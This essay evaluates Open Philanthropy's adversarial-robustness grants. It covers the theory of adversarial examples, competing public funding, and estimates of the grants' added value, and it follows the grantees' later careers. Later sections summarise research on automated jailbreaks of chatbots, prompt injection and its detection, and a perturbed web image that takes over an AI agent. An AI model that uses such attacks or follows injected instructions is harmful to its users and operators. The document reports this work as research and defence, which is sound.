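The later grants went both to researchers who had broken defences and to researchers who had built them. Wagner, Brendel and Mądry had helped break defences, while Xie had co-invented one of the four whose accuracy under attack fell to 0% in 2018. Raghunathan had a defence at the same conference, but the 2018 team left it out of its study because it came with a proof of robustness.

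RobustBench responded to these failures by excluding defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop on each input, because tests with a standard set of attacks can greatly overstate their robustness. It also accepts results from stronger attacks. For example, MeanSparse, a 2024 method, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack adapted to it lowered its score to 73.10%, and it now ranks second. This correction is much smaller than those of 2018.

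### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Mądry's group also tried to explain why adversarial examples exist. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, argued that a network may have to give up some ordinary accuracy to become robust, and proved this for a simple artificial dataset.

Each example in the dataset has a label y, either +1 or −1, one strong feature, and many weak features. The strong feature equals the label with probability p, say 95%. Each of the weak features, say 10,000 of them, is a random number with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is only 0.03. A single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting the label, but the sign of their average matches it 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained to maximize ordinary accuracy will therefore use the weak features.

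An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move the average of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so that the weak features together point to the wrong label. The strong feature hardly changes. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack, while one that uses only the weak features falls from 99.9% to 0.1%.

No cleverer classifier can escape this. If a classifier's ordinary accuracy is 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

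$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When p is 95%, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary data can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. An attacked example with a correct strong feature looks just like an ordinary example of the opposite label whose strong feature is wrong. To reach 99% on ordinary data, a classifier must follow the weak features in most such cases, so it mislabels most of the attacked examples that look the same.

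The team then trained real networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. With very little training data, adversarial training sometimes improved accuracy on unaltered images, especially digits. With more data, the robust networks were less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks.

Later robust networks also lose accuracy, though the loss has shrunk. Bunzel compared robust networks with undefended ones of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The average robust ImageNet network was 25 points behind the best undefended network in 2019 and about 14 behind in 2024.

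The proof doesn't show that the same choice is necessary for photographs. People recognise objects accurately, and changes this small rarely fool them, so features that are both reliable and robust probably exist, though today's networks may not find them.

### Bugs or features?

In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues developed the idea of weak features further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They proposed that images contain many patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the label. Training a network only for accuracy doesn't stop it from using these patterns, and an attacker can change them without visibly changing the image. On this account, adversarial examples exist because the network learned something true about the data rather than because it learned badly.

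Their main experiment tested whether such patterns could teach a network anything by themselves.

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Take each training picture, such as a dog, and pick another class at random, such as "cat".
3. Make a small change to the picture so that the network answers "cat". People still see a dog.
4. Label the changed picture "cat", and do the same for the whole training set. To a person, nearly all the labels now look wrong.
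5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

The new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, the researchers moved each class to the next one on the list, so every dog received the same wrong label. Anything a person could see in the pictures would mislead the network, but it still scored 43.7%. It must have learned from the small changes, and what it learned also applied to real photographs.

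The online journal Distill published several replies that year. In one, Nakkiran used a different method to make adversarial examples that would not fool other networks. A network trained on these with the false labels learned nothing useful about real pictures. Some adversarial examples are therefore just bugs, and Ilyas's group accepted that this was compatible with its claim that others are features.

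Goh asked whether robust features had leaked into the relabelled pictures. He found some leakage in the random version but very little in the stricter one, so the main result held. Wallace suggested that the new network in the original experiment might have been indirectly copying the first one. He trained a network only on pictures that an earlier network had misclassified, using the earlier network's wrong answers as labels, and it still learned to classify ordinary pictures fairly well. A network's mistakes evidently contain a good deal of information about what it has learned.

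Later work has weakened the claim that these patterns are features of the images in general. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested them with other training methods, such as teaching a network to fill in hidden parts of a picture. Non-robust features lost most of their usefulness under these methods, while robust features kept more of theirs. The non-robust features may be shortcuts that suit one way of training classifiers.

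Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation instead. They studied the set of all images that a network confidently classifies as, for instance, a cat. A small CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and for an undefended network this set extends in about 3,060 independent directions. Real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20, depending on the measure. The network's set fills so much of the space that almost any picture is close to an image in it, so an attacker needs to make only a small change. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were more robust, which fits the explanation, but even the most robust had sets far larger than a person's would be. This is a correlation, so shrinking the sets might not be what makes a network robust.

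Both accounts suggest that robust networks should process images more as people do. Tsipras's team had found encouraging signs of this. When they altered a picture to fool a robust network, it often came to resemble the wrong class to people too. But the similarity to human perception is limited. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The four networks used to make the images matched people's choices about half the time, but that figure means little because exactly one of the two networks had to agree with the person on every image.

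A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. Their answers matched people's 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Robust training had brought these networks partway towards human judgement, at least on images chosen to be difficult.

### Attackers who ignore the budget

Some of the field's leaders doubted that its standard problem had much to do with security. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues went through the situations researchers cited to justify their work and asked what a real attacker would do.

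A common example was a stop sign with subtle markings that make a self-driving car misread it. The critics pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over or cover it up. Nobody compares the sign with an earlier photograph, so the attacker gains little by keeping the change invisible. An attacker can often also find an ordinary input that the system gets wrong. The critics found few convincing cases in which an attacker would have to start from a given picture and make only changes that nobody could see. They wanted researchers to start from what attackers can do, which in some settings means submitting any input.

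This criticism is more serious for papers that claimed to make real systems secure than for people who, like Olsson, regard small changes as a toy problem. A defence that sacrifices accuracy on ordinary inputs to resist tiny changes could even make a system less secure, because it gives an attacker more ordinary mistakes to exploit.

Olsson had herself helped propose a harder test in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), written with Brown, Carlini, Goodfellow, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others. It was a contest with no perturbation budget. Defenders had to build a classifier that told birds from bicycles, and attackers could submit any image that human judges agreed clearly showed one or the other. A single confident mistake would defeat the classifier. It could decline to answer when unsure, but not so often that it became useless on ordinary pictures.

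The organisers chose a task that a child could do so that a failure would show that the difficulty lay in robustness and not in recognising the objects. The contest opened with a warm-up against a fixed set of attacks, in which some defences did well. The organisers planned to offer prizes in a later round open to all attackers, but that round does not appear to have taken place. RobustBench, which started in 2020, went back to fixed budgets. These are much easier to score because nobody has to judge what each picture shows.

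## Did so popular a field need philanthropic money?

Researchers had published well over 1,000 papers on adversarial examples before Open Philanthropy made its first large robustness grants, and two US government agencies were already funding this research. Much of the work the foundation funded would therefore probably have happened without it. The grants were most likely to make a difference where they paid for people or problems that the larger funders were not supporting.

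### How crowded was the field?

Carlini kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples and called it unfiltered in a reading guide for newcomers (Carlini, 2018). The list had more than 1,000 entries when the guide was last updated in November 2019. In August 2021, six months after Mądry's grant, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reported that over 3,000 papers had appeared since the first survey of the subject.

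The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to *New pages*, an announcement by a research group at Waseda University in Tokyo that has continued the count. By 1 September 2026 the group had added 2,806 more, about eight a day.

The figures for 2019 and 2021 are round minimums, but they suggest that very roughly 100 papers a month appeared around the time of the first grants. From then until September 2025, the average was about 200 a month.

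These counts cover much more than small changes to pictures. The Waseda group uses a program trained on Carlini's entries to find new papers, and keeps any that score 40% or higher. The results include papers on jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from. Researchers also still publish the older kind of work. Of the 40 papers from August 2026 that scored at least 90%, only about five are mainly about language models, judging by their titles. Others deal with traffic signs, malware detectors and cameras that detect people in thermal images.

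The number of papers is a poor guide to progress, because many published defences had not held up. One more average paper would add little, but a group that built lasting defences, or properly tested other people's, could add a lot. That is a good reason to fund Mądry or Wagner. However, other funders could see this too, so the strongest candidates for a grant probably needed it least.

### Who else was paying?

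The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, opened a four-year programme on adversarial robustness in February 2019. Its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), described a "rapidly proliferating field" in which attacks were outpacing defences and researchers were growing pessimistic.

DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that work against whole classes of attack, and realistic tests for comparing those defences. It already knew the limits of the standard image problem. It considered adversarial training promising but slow, and noted that the method protects only against changes measured in one chosen way. Each team working on defences had to handle still images and either audio or video. The programme also covered poisoned data, stickers on street signs and attackers who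 know almost nothing about the model.

Several teams won GARD money. Six researchers led by Tom Goldstein received $3.1 million over four years, according to the University of Maryland's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*. HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists $3,088,765 for the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. DARPA first committed $174,000 of that and added the rest as it extended the agreement to February 2024. Intel led another team with Georgia Tech and described the work as a "four-year, multimillion-dollar" effort.

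The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of academic computer science, had started funding the field earlier. In 2018 it chose Patrick McDaniel of Penn State to lead a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, with a five-year grant that Penn State put at nearly $10 million. The centre studies the security risks of machine learning in general, so adversarial examples are only part of its work.

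| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning | Nearly $10 million | 5 years |
| DARPA (GARD) | University of Maryland | $3.1 million | 4 years |
| DARPA (GARD) | Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | $3.09 million | To February 2024 |
| DARPA (GARD) | Intel and Georgia Tech | "Multimillion-dollar" | 4 years |
| Open Philanthropy | 15 researchers at ten universities | $6.78 million | Mostly 3 years |

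The three public awards with known amounts come to about $16 million, more than twice the total of Open Philanthropy's 17 grants. Total public funding must be higher, because it also includes funding for Intel's team and any other GARD awards.

DARPA was also spending heavily on a related problem through its Assured Autonomy programme, which looked for ways to guarantee that vehicles and other machines that learn will stay within safety limits. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $15.7 million for the programme in the 2018 budget year, $17.5 million in 2019 and a request for $25.6 million in 2020. Only some of this would count as robustness research, but the 2020 request alone was almost four times the total of all 17 Open Philanthropy grants.

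Public money was also available in amounts that suited a single laboratory. *NSF announces $78.2 million to support frontiers of cybersecurity, privacy research* describes a package of more than 225 new projects on computer security and privacy, the largest of which was the NSF centre. Excluding the centre, the average project received about $300,000, close to the $330,000 that Open Philanthropy gave Wagner, Song and Kolter. The projects covered all of computer security, so a robustness researcher had to compete with people working on very different problems.

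Some researchers received both public and private money. Dawn Song and Dan Boneh were members of the NSF centre, according to another member group's *Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. If the seven lead researchers had split the centre's funding equally, each would have received about $286,000 a year, while Song's grant from Open Philanthropy came to $110,000 a year. Song would very likely have kept working on machine learning security without the grant.

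The evidence on Mądry is harder to interpret. MIT's public award for robustness research ended in July 2021, five months after the date of his grant from Open Philanthropy. That grant may have kept a leading group going as its public money ran out. But a public funder had already paid for robustness research at MIT and might have done so again.

Companies paid for robustness research too, partly by employing researchers such as Goodfellow's team at Google Brain.

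Public funding has continued since the grants. In February 2026 DARPA awarded BAE Systems $3,888,370 under a new programme, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). That contract is worth more than half the total Open Philanthropy gave to the 15 researchers.

### How much was this for the foundation?

Robustness was a small part of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI. One outside reviewer of AI safety organisations estimated that the foundation spent about $68.5 million on AI in the year to late 2021. Most of that was a $47 million grant to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group in Washington, and a $12 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

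At least five of the robustness grants date from the same period, including the $330,792 for Shibani Santurkar, which Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)* dates to August 2021. The five total $2.43 million, which is just under 4% of the estimate but about a quarter of the roughly $9.5 million that remains without the two giant grants. Outside those two, robustness was therefore one of the foundation's larger AI commitments. Some of the undated grants may belong to the same year, which would raise the share.

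### Would someone else have paid?

The reviewer who made that estimate also proposed that safety research is less worth funding to the extent that it would happen anyway as a by-product of making AI more capable. The reviewer's example was self-driving cars, whose makers already have strong reasons to prevent crashes. Robustness research fits this description fairly well, because carmakers need their cars to read defaced stop signs and armies need image classifiers that work when an enemy is trying to fool them.

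The reviewer also said that research on present-day systems in general gives quick feedback, because researchers can test their ideas on real models. But the reviewer considered it easier to replace than research on superintelligent systems, which few people would do without a special interest in the danger.

Even a grant that a professor spends entirely on robustness may add less research on the subject than it appears to. Suppose Open Philanthropy pays for a laboratory's project that would otherwise have won $330,000 from the NSF. The laboratory does the same research either way, and the NSF gives the money to another applicant, perhaps someone who studies passwords, so Open Philanthropy has in effect paid for research on passwords. If the laboratory instead receives both grants and hires more students, Open Philanthropy's grant does add robustness research. Most cases probably fall between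 these two.

These objections are weaker if the aim was to learn about alignment from robustness research, rather than just to produce more of the usual robustness results. DARPA wanted AI systems that withstand deception, and its call gave researchers no particular reason to ask whether their findings also apply to a system that has learned the wrong goal. A foundation worried about misaligned AI could have paid researchers to study that question, but none of the published descriptions of the grants to Mądry, Kolter or Schmidt mentions it.

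### What might the larger funders have missed?

FAR.AI accepted in 2023 that the field was crowded but thought that some parts of it might still be neglected. Several such gaps may have existed around 2021, though the evidence for them varies.

The case for philanthropic money is most convincing for junior researchers. GARD stopped taking proposals in April 2019, so anyone who set up a laboratory later had missed it. Large public awards also tend to favour established teams, while someone at the start of a career may depend on one or two small grants. The five early-career grants account for a third of the money. However, two of the recipients, Schmidt and Tsipras, were already well known for their work with Mądry and were likely to appeal to other funders.

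A weaker argument is that philanthropists could have funded research on neglected threat models, such as attackers who ignore the perturbation budget. But GARD already covered many such attackers, including ones who combine several attacks at once. Open Philanthropy's clearest contribution was only $2,351 towards a study of "unforeseen adversaries". The published descriptions of the larger grants did not require researchers to go beyond the standard problem.

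GARD did leave one important gap in the study of attacks, because DARPA barred its teams from developing new ones and had them build defences against attacks that others had already published. Yet new adaptive attacks had done the most to show which defences worked, so money for groups that broke defences, such as Wagner's and Brendel's, could support work that DARPA excluded. The NSF's centre shows no sign of such a rule, and its stated purpose included understanding the security risks of machine learning.

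Language models were another gap. GARD covered images, audio and video, and its closest approach to text was a plan to test systems that transcribe a limited set of spoken words. A funder who expected language models to become powerful could have had a large influence in 2021 by paying robustness groups to study them. Open Philanthropy did not mention language models in its descriptions of the grants to Mądry, Kolter, Schmidt, Tsipras and Jia, so it does not appear to have made studying them a condition.

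Public funders have since begun to fill this gap. DARPA has given $1.8 million to researchers at Maryland and New York University for work on language models, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*. The team plans to defend the models against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and to develop mathematical guarantees of reliable answers, partly with a form of smoothing. One of its members, Furong Huang, was also on Maryland's team for GARD, an earlier DARPA project, which shows that a robustness researcher could move into language models on public money.

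A private grant can also leave researchers freer to change direction. GARD teams had to complete three phases of work, undergo evaluations in a shared testbed, and produce a set list of deliverables. Open Philanthropy named only a broad subject for most of its grants, so a group that lost interest in small changes to images could probably have used the money for a different robustness problem. But a group can just as easily use that freedom to continue what it was doing anyway, which is a drawback for the funder.

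Finally, a foundation could build ties between robustness researchers and people who worked on alignment. DARPA and the NSF had no evident interest in doing this, so other funders were least likely to replace this part of the programme. It may also have been possible to do cheaply. In 2018 Open Philanthropy had hoped that $100,000 for Boneh and Tramèr would nudge the field in a good direction. If the purpose was to build a relationship with a leading professor, $1.43 million seems more than it should take.

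### An illustrative calculation

Additionality is the work that happened because of a grant and would not have happened without it. For a funder concerned with alignment, only some of that work matters. A simple way to combine the two ideas is

$$\text{added relevant work} = G \times n \times r$$

where G is the size of the grant, n is the share of the work that no one else would have paid for, and r is the share that is relevant to alignment. The values of n and r below are invented for illustration.

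| Grant | Amount (G) | Not replaceable (n) | Relevant (r) | Added relevant work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, MIT | $1,430,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | $143,000 |
| Early-career grant | $330,792 | 0.9 | 0.5 | $149,000 |
| Mądry, pessimistic | $1,430,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | $28,600 |
| Mądry, optimistic | $1,430,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | $572,000 |

In the first two rows, a grant less than a quarter the size of the other adds slightly more relevant work. This is an example of how a smaller grant could contribute more, not evidence that it did. If n and r were the same for both, the larger grant, to MIT, would add more than four times as much. The results in the last two rows differ by a factor of 20, although neither set of assumptions is absurd.

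The formula also assumes that the relevant work is spread evenly over the work that would and would not have happened anyway. This matters a great deal. Take the first row again, where half of Mądry's work is replaceable and a fifth of it is relevant:

- If other funders would have paid for all of the relevant fifth, the grant added no relevant work.
- If they would have paid only for work with no bearing on alignment, the whole relevant fifth depended on the grant, and it added $286,000.
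- If relevance had nothing to do with who would pay, the answer is $143,000, as in the table.

The first case is plausible if the most relevant results were also the group's best, which any funder would have gladly supported. The second is plausible if public funders mainly wanted secure products.

Another of the foundation's programmes provides a little evidence about r. The same outside reviewer looked at the publications of doctoral students who received Open Philanthropy's AI fellowships in 2018 and 2019. More than half published nothing relevant to AI safety in 2019, 2020 or 2021, and only two co-wrote a paper the reviewer considered highly relevant. The reviewer only scanned abstracts, and the foundation did not intend to limit the fellowships to safety. But the fellowships, like the funding for Mądry's group, gave talented academics money and largely let them choose their own problems,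 so a value of 0.2 for his group is not obviously too low.

The records that would determine n are mostly private. The most useful would be the groups' other grant applications from 2020 to 2023, including failed ones. If Jia or Xie had applied elsewhere for the same project and been turned down, n would be high for that grant. The funding notes in papers by Mądry's group from 2017 to 2023 would show which funders supported the work before the grant and whether they continued afterward. Budgets would show whether a grant paid for extra students or for people the laboratory already employed. For r, the best records would be the recipients' reports to the foundation and a list of the papers each grant paid for.

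Even with all of these, the formula would measure the amount of work in dollars but not its quality. It would also leave out the effect of a grant that led a student to spend a career on alignment, which might matter more than any paper written during the three years.

### What did the foundation fund next?

Open Philanthropy's later funding gives some indication of what it thought of this approach. In 2023 it put $5 million towards Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, an NSF programme for research on the safety of AI systems that learn. That is almost three-quarters of the total of its 17 robustness grants, and this time it gave the money through the public funder.

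When a foundation joins a public programme, the additionality of its grant also depends on what the public funder would have done alone. If the foundation's $5 million persuaded the NSF to put its own money into safety, the effect could be larger than the grant. If the NSF would have run the same programme at full size anyway, the foundation merely saved the government some money. The partnership suggests that Open Philanthropy saw the NSF as a useful way to reach academics, and perhaps that it wanted a say in what a much larger funder asked them to study.

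The foundation returned to the subject under its own name in 2025 with the *TAIS RFP*, its call for technical safety research. The call offered about $40 million across 21 research areas, nearly six times the total of the earlier robustness grants, and listed adversarial machine learning first. The foundation evidently did not think the field was too crowded to need its money.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call concentrates on language models, whereas its earlier grants were mostly for robustness research in general. It also invites alternatives to adversarial training, the method that made Mądry's group famous. Part of this change must reflect the rise of chatbots, which would have altered almost any funder's priorities. It is harder to explain the more detailed instructions that way. In 2021 Open Philanthropy largely trusted good robustness researchers to choose their own problems, but by 2025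 it was telling applicants which problems it wanted them to solve.

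## What did the funded researchers go on to do?

Most of the funded researchers moved away from adversarial examples in the years after their grants. Of 13 recipients who together got about 95% of the money, three went on to work mainly on language-model safety, nine on other kinds of machine learning, and one on the robustness of image models. None made misaligned models a main subject.

These counts are based on the researchers' best-known later papers and the jobs they took. They involve some judgement, because most of the groups publish on several subjects. For Mądry's group, the funding notes in its papers also show who paid. Such notes are weak evidence of what a grant achieved, because researchers thank everyone who paid for any part of a project and may thank a funder for work they would have done anyway.

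### Mądry's group turned to data

The group's interests began to change before the grant. On Mądry's own list of selected papers, all six from 2019 concern adversarial robustness. Only one of the six from 2021 does, and it reverses the usual technique to design objects that are easier for a network to recognise. Another 2021 paper, which measures how much classifiers rely on the background of a picture, appeared at a conference with a submission deadline in autumn 2020, some months before the award date of Mądry's grant.

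Research on dataset bias continued during the grant years. Saachi Jain, one of Mądry's doctoral students, worked on finding the kinds of picture on which a classifier fails, and on whether a bias in a network's first training set survives when someone retrains it for another task. Such bias can cause errors without an attacker, as when a classifier trained on pictures of cows in pastures fails to recognize a cow on a beach.

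The most sustained new line of work was data attribution, the study of which training examples caused a model to answer as it did. Ilyas, Park and colleagues laid the groundwork in *Datamodels* (2022), with a method that handles one test image at a time.

1. Train many networks, each on a different random part of the training set.
2. For each network, record the margin on the test picture, meaning how far the correct answer leads the strongest wrong one.
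3. Fit a simple formula that predicts the margin from the list of training pictures used.

The formula is a sum:

$$\text{margin}(x; S) \approx w_0 + \sum_{j \in S} w_j$$

Here x is the test picture, S is the set of training pictures used, and w_j is the estimated effect of including picture j. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, so a few training pictures account for each answer.

Suppose the margin on a photo of a boat is 2, and 20 training pictures have weights adding up to 2.5. The formula then predicts that a network trained without those 20 pictures would have a margin of −0.5 and misclassify the boat. Such predictions turned out to be accurate. Ilyas's team admitted that it had very little reason to expect such a simple sum to describe the training of a deep network.

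Training thousands of networks takes a lot of computation, so Park, Georgiev and colleagues replaced most of the training with an approximation in *TRAK* (2023). With 100 networks, the new method was about as good as the old one with 50,000 at finding training pictures whose removal flips an answer.

They also tried it on a language model that had learned facts from short texts. Retraining without the texts that the method ranked highest reduced accuracy on those facts by 34%, while retraining without the texts that actually stated the facts reduced it by only 12%. The second drop may have been smaller because the model combined other facts. For example, a model that has read that the largest pyramid is in Giza, and elsewhere that Giza is in Egypt, may be able to name the pyramid's country without having seen the full statement.

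This could matter for alignment, because a developer who finds an unwanted behavior in a model would want to know which training data produced it. However, the experiment dealt with plain facts and used a small model.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues applied the same idea to the text a chatbot reads before it answers. In *ContextCite* (2024), they removed parts of that text, recorded how the probability of the answer changed, and fitted another simple formula to the results. The method can help find prompt injections. When an attack had succeeded, the planted instruction ranked as the most influential part of the text more than 95% of the time. Some part of the text ranks first even when there is no attack, however, so a person still has to check whether that part is one.

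A further paper, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), greatly reduced the computation needed to trace a statement to its sources. It used attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that set how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. Training the method takes about as much computation as running the language model 64,000 times. After that, tracing a statement takes less than half the time of a single run.

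The researchers also used it on a model that writes out its reasoning, to trace which intermediate steps influenced the final answer. This is probably the closest the group's work came to alignment in these years, because people who hope to supervise a model by reading its reasoning need to know whether that reasoning led to the answer.

### Attacks that protect photographs

The group applied robustness methods directly in one of its projects, on AI image editing. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023) describes how people can protect themselves by slightly altering a photo before they post it, so that an AI editor can't produce a convincing fake from it.

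The stronger version of the method looks for the change δ that solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \|f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{target}}\|_2^2$$

where f is the image editor and the target is something useless, such as a plain grey picture. The budget ε and the search by projected gradient steps come straight from adversarial training. Running the search through the whole editing process took more memory than a large graphics chip had, so the group ran it through only a few of the editor's steps.

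In one example, Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, turned a photo of two men watching tennis into a wedding picture. When the photo had the protective change, the men no longer appeared in wedding suits. The group also measured how much 60 edits of protected photos differed from edits of the originals, with a higher score meaning a bigger difference. Random noise scored 83 and the stronger protection scored 168.

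In the paper, the group acknowledged that cropping or rotating the photo might remove the protection, and that it might not work against later editing models. They proposed that developers supply the protection themselves and train each new model so that the old protective changes still work on it. This would require the developers' cooperation or a law.

The concern about later editors was justified. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that this type of protection does not work against commercial editors, whose internal design is secret. Searching for a protective change by sending such an editor thousands of test images would cost more than $50 per photo. The project was useful research on misuse but has little bearing on whether a model pursues the right goal.

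### Who paid for the work?

The published grant records don't show whether Mądry had other funding, but the funding notes show that he had a good deal. Before the grant, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) listed each researcher's funding separately. Mądry's came from two NSF awards and a DARPA contract.

| Paper | Date | NSF | DARPA | Open Philanthropy |
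|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues (Mądry's funding only) | February 2020 | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Datamodels* | February 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* | February 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *TRAK* | March 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *ContextCite* | September 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Learning to Attribute with Attention* | April 2025 | No | No | Yes |

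The same DARPA contract and one of the NSF awards appear in the papers from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 papers also list an NSF award that the earlier ones don't, and the US Air Force helped pay for *TRAK*. Open Philanthropy therefore added to Mądry's public funding rather than replacing it. The first data attribution papers would probably have appeared without the foundation's money, though perhaps later or with fewer people.

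The case is stronger for the last two papers, both about language models, because by 2025 Open Philanthropy was the only funder the group named. But the group described the work as "supported in part", and some of its students had funding that such acknowledgements may leave out. Engstrom, who worked on data attribution, had a Google fellowship, and Jain had fellowships from Apple and Two Sigma, an investment firm.

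The dates are also a little odd, because Open Philanthropy's three-year grant would have ended in early 2024 if it began when it was awarded. The group may have spent the money slowly, or the foundation may have given it more. The notes include no grant number for Open Philanthropy, so it's unclear from them which happened.

### From MIT to OpenAI

In March 2023 Mądry was still at MIT, directing its Center for Deployable Machine Learning and co-leading its AI Policy Forum, according to the biography that the US Congress (2023) published for a hearing. Later that year he took leave to join OpenAI. He set up the Preparedness team there to evaluate models for "catastrophic risks" before release, as described in Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports*.

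Madry did not hold the post for long. In November 2023 he was one of three senior researchers who resigned when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he came back when Altman did. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning, according to NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Altman called the new project very important, and Reuters (2024) reported that two other executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, would take over Preparedness. Better reasoning makes a model more capable in general, so this was a move away from safety work in the usual sense.

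Candela later left the team too, and OpenAI then told Obsolete that it had spread the team's work across several teams (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). In December 2025, OpenAI was advertising for a new head of preparedness (Fortune, 2025). Mądry has since left the company for a new venture on the economic effects of AI, according to AIChief.

Several of Mądry's former students also went to OpenAI, some to work on safety and others on capabilities. Jain led the team that trains OpenAI's models to be safe and reliable, which also studies deception by models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Jain became interim head of safety systems in mid-2026, in a reorganisation that put the safety teams under a vice-president responsible for both research and safety. Hadi Salman, whose doctorate was on robust and reliable machine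 learning, became a research lead working on "advancing the frontier of large language models". Tsipras and Santurkar, who had their own grants at Stanford after leaving Mądry's group, also joined OpenAI as researchers.

Jain's career is the best example of someone from a funded robustness group reaching an influential job in alignment. Open Philanthropy's part in it is hard to establish, because Jain credits the two fellowships for research support and the foundation's money went to the group.

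### What the other recipients did

Of the funded researchers, Zico Kolter moved most fully into language-model safety. In 2023 he, Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson wrote *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which showed that a computer could find strings of text that jailbreak many chatbots. Kolter, Fredrikson and Zou then founded Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses and sells protection against attacks.

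OpenAI appointed Kolter to its board in August 2024. The next month it made him chair of the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay the release of a model until the company has dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, he stayed on the board of the nonprofit parent and gained the right to observe the for-profit company's board meetings. His grant was much smaller than Mądry's, but he now has more formal authority over safety at a leading AI company than any other recipient.

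The two Berkeley professors stayed closer to computer security. David Wagner's group turned to defending chatbots against prompt injection. Dawn Song's group studied the security of language models and AI agents, including how well agents can find and exploit software flaws.

| Researcher | Main later work | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Kolter | Attacks on chatbots and protection against them | Language-model safety |
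| Wagner | Defences against prompt injection | Language-model safety |
| Song | Security of language models and AI agents | Language-model safety |
| Mądry | Data attribution, then reasoning at OpenAI | General machine learning |
| Schmidt | Large datasets for training image and language models | General machine learning |
| Brendel | How vision models generalise and how to interpret them | General machine learning |
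| Bethge | Evaluation and continued training of large models | General machine learning |
| Raghunathan | How models behave after fine-tuning and on unfamiliar data | General machine learning |
| Tsipras | Language models, at Stanford and then OpenAI | General machine learning |
| Santurkar | Opinions expressed by language models, then OpenAI | General machine learning |
| Jia | How language models learn from examples and memorise text | General machine learning |
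| Xie | Vision models and models that combine images and text | General machine learning |
| Hein | Robustness of image models, including those inside chatbots | Image robustness |

The three researchers in the first class received $990,000, about 15% of the robustness money. The nine in general machine learning received $5.1 million.

The table leaves out Xiao and Zhang, who received the smallest totals. Xiao would belong in the first class because in 2023 he co-developed a well-known method for generating jailbreaks automatically.

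Matthias Hein is the only one of the 13 who stayed mainly with the original problem, and he too adapted it to chatbots. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), he and his colleagues applied adversarial training to the part of a chatbot that reads images. Francesco Croce was Hein's doctoral student, and Maksym Andriushchenko worked with Hein before starting a doctorate in Lausanne. The two wrote a 2024 paper with Nicolas Flammarion on jailbreaking leading chatbots with simple adaptive attacks. Andriushchenko now leads a research group on AI safety and alignment in Tübingen.

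### How many worked on alignment?

Whether the funded groups went on to do alignment research depends almost entirely on how the term is defined. No group qualifies under a strict definition, which counts only groups whose main subject is misaligned models. Kolter, Wagner and Song work mostly on misuse or ordinary computer security.

If all language-model safety work counts as alignment, those three researchers qualify. Mądry could also qualify because he set up the Preparedness team, which would make four of the 13, although his group's papers were mostly on other topics.

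The loosest definition counts anyone who has worked on language-model safety at all. At least eight of the 13 then qualify, because four more have co-written relevant papers:

- Ludwig Schmidt was one of Carlini's co-authors on the 2023 paper that treated jailbreaks as adversarial examples.
- Aditi Raghunathan helped to show in 2024 that a small change to one picture on a website can take over an AI agent that reads the site.
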